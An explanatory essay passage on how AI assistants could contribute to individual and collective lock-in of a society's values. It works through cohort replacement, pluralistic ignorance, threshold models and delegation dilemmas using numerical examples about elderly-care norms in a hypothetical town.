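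The bot's behaviour made little difference either. It gave everything in some groups, nothing in others, and matched the previous average in the rest, but the other members gave similar amounts in all three cases. One committed member out of four is 25%, the share that was enough to tip the naming groups. But people in the naming game gained by using the same name as their partners, while here copying a generous bot would have cost them 62.5% of every extra token. People here also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell that one member was giving everything. Mutzner and colleagues think that this anonymity may explain why the label had no effect, and that people might respond differently to an AI whose choices everyone can see. They also point to an earlier experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines.

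After the last round, each participant chose once whether to cooperate with a member of their former group, who was in fact simulated. People who had given more in the group were more likely to cooperate, whether or not the group had supposedly included an AI. Mutzner and colleagues interpret this as the group's norm carrying over, but generous people may simply have been generous in both games. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to create strong norms in some groups and weak ones in others at random, which the bots failed to do. The choice also came minutes after the group game, so it provides little evidence about whether a norm would last once people returned to their daily lives.

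## How collective lock-in differs from individual lock-in

A town's values can change even when every resident is stuck, because people die and have children. A town can also be stuck when none of its residents is, because people follow norms, which depend on what they expect of each other as well as on what each of them values. This difference between a town and its residents is easy to miss in models that treat a group's values as the average of its members'. In the personal-assistant model, for example, a connected town lags behind drifting conditions by as many steps as Carla does alone.

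### Settled people in a changing society

Sociologists have two main accounts of how a society's views change. In one, adults keep updating their views as they learn new things. In the other, people form their views early in life and mostly keep them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared them on 183 survey items, using data from people surveyed several times. The second account fitted the data better.

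Public opinion changes even when individuals keep their views, because younger people replace older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey write in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* that this replacement explains much of the change, although gay rights seem to be an exception. They compared 56 items from surveys taken around the world between 1981 and 2020, and found that replacement matters more for topics that people find hard to discuss. That makes sense, since people can't easily persuade each other about topics they avoid. What children owe their parents may be one of those topics.

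Suppose the town's average view is 8, where 10 means that children should provide all the care. Each year 2% of the adults die or leave and are replaced by young adults whose view is 4. Nobody ever changes their mind. After 34 years the town's average is 6, and after 69 years it is 5. So the town isn't locked in, even though every resident is.

An assistant could slow this down without changing any settled adult's views. Suppose young people form their views partly by asking an assistant that has learned from what current residents write. If a share b of each new adult's view comes from the town's current average and the rest from their own circumstances, the gap closes by 2% × (1 − b) a year.

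| Share b of a new adult's view that comes from the town's average | Years until the town has moved halfway to 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 69 |
| 0.9 | About 350 |
| 1 | Never |

Children learned from their elders long before AI, so b was never zero. The assistant adds to the problem only if it raises b, and it could lower b by showing young people views from outside the town. Nobody seems to have measured the assistant's effect on b. If b is below 1, the result is a delay rather than permanent lock-in, but for most purposes a delay of several centuries is close to permanent.

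Adults may also be less settled than Kiley and Vaisey's result suggests. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions, and suggests that surveys covering only a few years can miss this. Kratz (2025) found in a long-running German survey that differences in concern about immigration between education levels grew as people aged, as well as from one generation to the next. The basic point still holds, because it only requires that a society can change while its members stay the same.

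### Norms that people keep up against their own wishes

A group can also be stuck while its members are ready to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm, and so follow it, if they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Neither condition requires people to privately approve of the norm, so it can survive after everyone has privately turned against it.

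In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla would all now prefer a care home for their parents, but each thinks the other two would look down on anyone who used one. All three keep their parents at home, and each takes the others' choice as proof that they believe in home care.

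The economist Timur Kuran built a model of how such a situation ends. In Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, people choose which side to support in public by weighing two things: the rewards of being on a popular side, and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. Kuran leaves the formulas general, but a simple version is enough to see what happens. Let x be a person's private view, from 0 (the old arrangement) to 1 (change), and let S be the share of people they expect to support change in public. Then the two choices are worth

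supporting the old arrangement: (1 − S) + 2(1 − x)

supporting change: S + 2x

The weight of 2 on honesty is invented. Suppose everyone in the town is at x = 0.7, so they all lean toward change. If they expect nobody to speak up for change, supporting the old arrangement is worth 1.6 and supporting change is worth 1.4, so they all defend family care in public. Once they expect more than 10% to speak up, they all switch. The norm is very stable while expectations stay the same, but a small shift in them makes it collapse.

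This could explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he was gone 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. *Now out of Never* gives a similar explanation for the fall of the Eastern European governments in 1989. But hidden preferences are hard to observe beforehand, so almost any sudden change can seem to fit the theory afterwards.

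Assistants could strengthen this kind of norm because they learn largely from what people write, and nobody in this town writes in favour of a care home. If Ben asks what people there think, the assistant may accurately report what they say but mislead him about what they want. But people may also tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell their neighbours. If its developer published anonymous totals of these views, with people's consent, the town could learn what its residents privately want, as it would from a secret ballot.

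### How one person can stop a change

In the simplified town above, everyone has the same private view, so they all switch together. Real people differ, as they do in Kuran's full model, and then the outcome can depend on very few of them. The classic example comes from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, but the same reasoning applies to strikes, voting or using a care home.

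Suppose the 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to act. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have acted. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but only the first person would act, because everyone else would need to see at least two people already acting.

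An assistant could easily make a change of this size. Suppose the five people with thresholds from 1 to 5 each ask whether to apply for a place in a care home, and the assistant suggests waiting until one more family has tried it. The average threshold rises by only 0.05, but 99 people who would have acted now don't. A survey of the town's values would almost certainly show no effect. The assistant could do the same without changing anyone's threshold, by making it harder for everyone else to see that one of the families had acted. If a change had stalled because it was one person short, an assistant that gave slightly bolder advice could restart it.

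That arrangement of thresholds is artificial, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average is 25, the number of people who act rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation grows to about 12.2. Just above that, nearly everyone acts. The number of people who act stops changing once it equals the number whose thresholds it meets, so we can calculate what happens if the standard deviation starts at 13 and an assistant moves every threshold slightly toward the average.

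| How far the assistant moves people toward the average | Average threshold | Standard deviation | People who eventually act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25 | 13.0 | Nearly 100 |
| 4% of the way | 25 | 12.5 | Nearly 100 |
| 8% of the way | 25 | 12.0 | 4 |
| 20% of the way | 25 | 10.4 | 1 |

The average threshold stays the same, but the few people who were willing to go first have become more cautious. Loss of variety can therefore hold a norm in place even if the assistant is neutral about it. Losing variety can also have the opposite effect. If the standard deviation were 50, about 90 people would act, because some thresholds would be too high to reach. Reducing the variety would lower those thresholds, so more people would act.

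Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that much of this fragility disappears if people occasionally act before their threshold is met or hold back after it is, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew groups of 100 from a population at Granovetter's critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, the behavior spread widely in only a quarter of the groups. With the small errors, it spread widely in all of them within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about 10 rounds, while groups of 10 remained hard to predict.

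With the same amount of randomness, the assistant in the table would have to move people in a large town more than a third of the way toward the average to stop the change, instead of 8%. A slight moderating influence is therefore more dangerous in a family or a small council than in a whole country. But people may behave less randomly when a decision could lose them their neighbours' respect, and some acts, such as selling a parent's house, are hard to reverse.

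Real assistants may lean toward caution. In the study by Wynes and colleagues, chatbots supported existing policies about twice as often as new ones. Nobody has tested whether this caution affects the people who would otherwise go first.

### The two conditions compared

| | Individual lock-in | Collective lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| What is stuck | One person's values | The distribution of values in a group, or a norm the group shares |
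| What causes it | An assistant with an outdated picture of the person, too much agreement, or settled habits | People's expectations of each other, a source they all rely on, or choices that pay only if others make them too |
| How to leave | Alone, by reconsidering or by dropping the assistant | Often only together with others |
| Whether alternatives survive | Yes, because other people still hold them | Perhaps not, or only in private |
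| How to measure it | Follow one person through a change in reasons or conditions | Follow the whole group through such a change, and compare what people say in public and in private |
| How to reverse it | New experiences, or an assistant that keeps up | A joint switch, a secret vote, new rules, or new members |

The biggest practical difference is in how people leave. Carla can stop using her assistant if it keeps her in her old view, but that won't free her from the town's expectations, because her neighbours will still judge her. Similarly, in the feedback model of Qiu and colleagues, one person who stops listening doesn't break the loop for everyone else, and the more users there are, the less trust each of them needs for the loop to continue.

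In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) describes an unusually clear example of a group leaving a convention together. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left in cars that mostly had the steering wheel on the left, which made it hard to see when overtaking. A driver who moved to the right alone would have caused an accident, so the country had to change the rule for everyone at once.

Jansson explains this sort of lock-in more broadly by the way customs, beliefs and technologies depend on each other. Cars made suburbs practical, for example, and people in suburbs then needed cars. Similarly, in a town that relies on family care, houses may be built with a spare room and employers may expect people to take time off for their parents. Even if all the residents came to prefer a care home, their houses and jobs might still suit the old arrangement. Jansson expects such systems to stay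 stable for a long time and then change quickly once enough of their parts no longer fit together. But many of his examples of lock-in are technologies or conventions, and a shared value may change more gradually.

### When delegating makes sense for each person

People can also get stuck in a bad arrangement through choices that are sensible for each of them. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) applies this idea to checking AI output and describes two kinds of lock-in that match individual and collective lock-in quite well. In "throughput lock-in", a person who trusts the AI and wants a lot of output gets used to accepting its answers without checking them. In "delegation lock-in", people who would rather check the answers give up checking because everyone else is working faster.

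Hila models the payoff from delegating as the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a benefit from doing what others do. Quality falls as delegation spreads, because errors build up and people get worse at spotting them. Hila gives no numbers, so suppose checking takes twice the effort of delegating. Checking keeps quality at 1, while the quality of delegated work falls from 1 to 0.4 as everyone takes up delegating. The benefit of doing what others do is 0.3 times the share of people making the same choice.

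| Share of people who delegate | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Everyone | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Each person gets 0.2 more by delegating, whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and gets 0.7. If they had all kept checking, they would each have got 0.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and they all end up worse off.

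A joint switch like Sweden's wouldn't solve this. Once everyone in Sweden drove on the right, nobody had a reason to go back. But if everyone here agreed to start checking again, each of them would gain by breaking the agreement. To prevent that, they would need a lasting change in the payoffs, and Hila suggests rules on disclosure, audits and penalties. If the benefit of company were twice as large, at 0.6, everyone would get 1.1 if all of them checked and 1.0 if all of them delegated. Nobody would gain by switching alone in either case, so one joint switch would be enough. Hila describes delegation lock-in as partly a prisoner's dilemma and partly a matter of critical mass, but the remedy depends on which it is.

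Hila also thinks a mixed outcome is plausible, in which a minority keeps checking and stops the rest from delegating completely. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on how often any of these outcomes occurs.

It is also about the quality of work and knowledge, not values, but people can delegate moral thinking too. Suppose the town's council asks residents for their views on elderly care, and most of them have an assistant write the reply. Each saves an evening and loses almost nothing, since one letter rarely changes a decision. The council then receives several thousand versions of the assistant's opinion. Residents who did think it over might conclude that their own letters wouldn't stand out, and stop making the effort.

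### Whether anyone is left to copy

When Carla is stuck at 10, Ana is still at 1, and the town can learn from Ana if conditions change. A group that has lost its alternatives has nobody to learn from. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could cause this loss of alternatives in skills.

In each generation of their model, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. They usually fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, and the size of that variation is β. With enough people, somebody gets lucky and does better than the original. The variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. If there are N people and everyone copies the same person, the most likely gain in the top skill from one generation to the next is

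β × ln N − α

AI reduces both α and β because people make fewer mistakes but also produce more similar results. Zhong and colleagues compare using AI as a complement, for suggestions, with using it as a substitute that does most of the work. In one comparison, complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitute use halves both. The table applies these cuts to 1,000 people, with invented starting values of α = 5 and β = 1.

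| How people use AI | Average learner, compared with the person they copied | Most likely gain in the top skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −4.4 | 1.9 |
| As a complement | −3.5 | 2.6 |
| As a substitute | −2.2 | 1.0 |

The average person does best by letting AI do the work (substitute use). But halving both α and β halves the gain in the top skill, whatever their starting values, so the group advances more slowly. In the simulations, groups that started with some substitute users were ahead at first, but groups that started with some complement users overtook them after 18 generations. When people could copy how anyone else in the population used AI, substitute use always took over because its users were doing better at the time.

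Boundaries between groups could prevent this. Zhong and colleagues split 1,000 people into three groups whose members mostly met each other. Groups with complement users then had time to pull ahead, and the others began to copy them. In one run, keeping 85% of encounters within the group was enough, but a larger set of runs with different settings required more than about 90%. Most people who use the internet are probably less separated than that.

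They acknowledge that the model they build on has little direct empirical support, and that their own version has only one AI system. People who use several systems might keep more variety. The model also needs a score that shows everyone who is most skilled, and there is no agreed score for values. The part about variety still carries over, since an assistant could help each resident think through elderly care while leaving the town with fewer answers to choose from.

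### What works against lock-in

Agreement by itself isn't lock-in, and losing a view such as the defence of slavery can be progress. If a town's residents come to agree because they listened to each other and found one side's reasons better, it would be strange to try to preserve the old disagreement for the sake of variety.

Majorities are also less secure than some of these models suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites experiments in which people passed ideas along a chain, and minority versions beat the majority version when they better fit how people think. The tipping experiments with committed minorities also support this. These results are stronger evidence that majority views can change than that they will improve, because an idea that is easy to remember isn't necessarily a better one.

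Competition between assistants should help against lock-in if the assistants differ. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, because Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models from different developers gave answers within the same small part of the range of human values. A developer could build a business on an assistant with different values, but customers would first have to know which values the existing assistants lack.

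Groups also like to distinguish themselves from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of England's Roundheads and Cavaliers, who treated the length of a man's hair as a sign of his politics and religion. If one neighbourhood came to associate the assistant's view with the other neighbourhood, it might reject the view for that reason alone. This protects variety between groups, but often by enforcing conformity within them. The Amish, for example, have kept their way of life distinct from their neighbours' by limiting members' choices.

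New generations will keep arriving, and they didn't choose their elders' norms. How much this loosens collective lock-in depends on where young people get their views, as in the example with b. If they rely on assistants more than their parents do, generational replacement could become a weaker source of change while adults are also changing less.

Outside evidence is the most reliable corrective for beliefs about facts, but it can be surprisingly weak at changing norms. Bicchieri points out that corruption can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse. People may know that an arrangement is failing and still wait for others to act first. Once they do act, the norm can change quickly, as it did with smoking in public without asking permission.

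### Telling reasoned agreement from lock-in

The level of agreement in the town can't show whether good reasons persuaded people or they are stuck in their views, so someone would have to examine why they still agree.

The easiest check is to ask residents in private what they think and what they believe their neighbours think. If most people privately want a care home but believe that few others do, their expectations of each other are keeping the norm in place. The council could then publish the result and see whether the norm changes. If people's guesses about each other are accurate, this explanation is unlikely, although they might all hold the same view for bad reasons.

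Another check is to compare the town with similar towns that use a different assistant or none. If they reach the same view separately, the assistant probably isn't the cause. However, the towns' agreement could reflect a common bias rather than a good reason. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups with no contact with each other invented similar systems of categories, although their members thought quite differently. They attribute this to weak mental biases that people share.

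Researchers could also give randomly chosen residents strong or weak arguments for or against the town's view. People who agree for reasons should respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, whichever side the arguments support. People who are stuck would hardly respond to either, and people who follow whatever they heard last would respond to strong and weak arguments alike. Pausing the assistant for some residents would show whether it is still sustaining the view. If the view stays the same without it, people may have good reasons for holding it, or their underlying opinions may have changed permanently.

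All of these checks have trouble with values that ought to resist change. If someone offered the town a clever argument for slavery, we would hope that nobody changed their mind. Their refusal wouldn't be lock-in, because the argument, however clever, wouldn't be a good reason to change. But whoever runs the test then has to decide which reasons are good, and people in a dispute about values often disagree about that.

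Researchers could get around this problem by letting the residents set the standard. They could ask each resident in advance what would make them reconsider. Carla might say she would think again if most families no longer had a child living nearby. If half the young people then moved away and neither she nor her neighbours thought about the question again, they would be stuck by their own standards. If they did think again and kept their view, that would be some evidence that they hold it for reasons. The method misses reasons that nobody thought of in advance, and people who have only heard one side may not be able to think of many.
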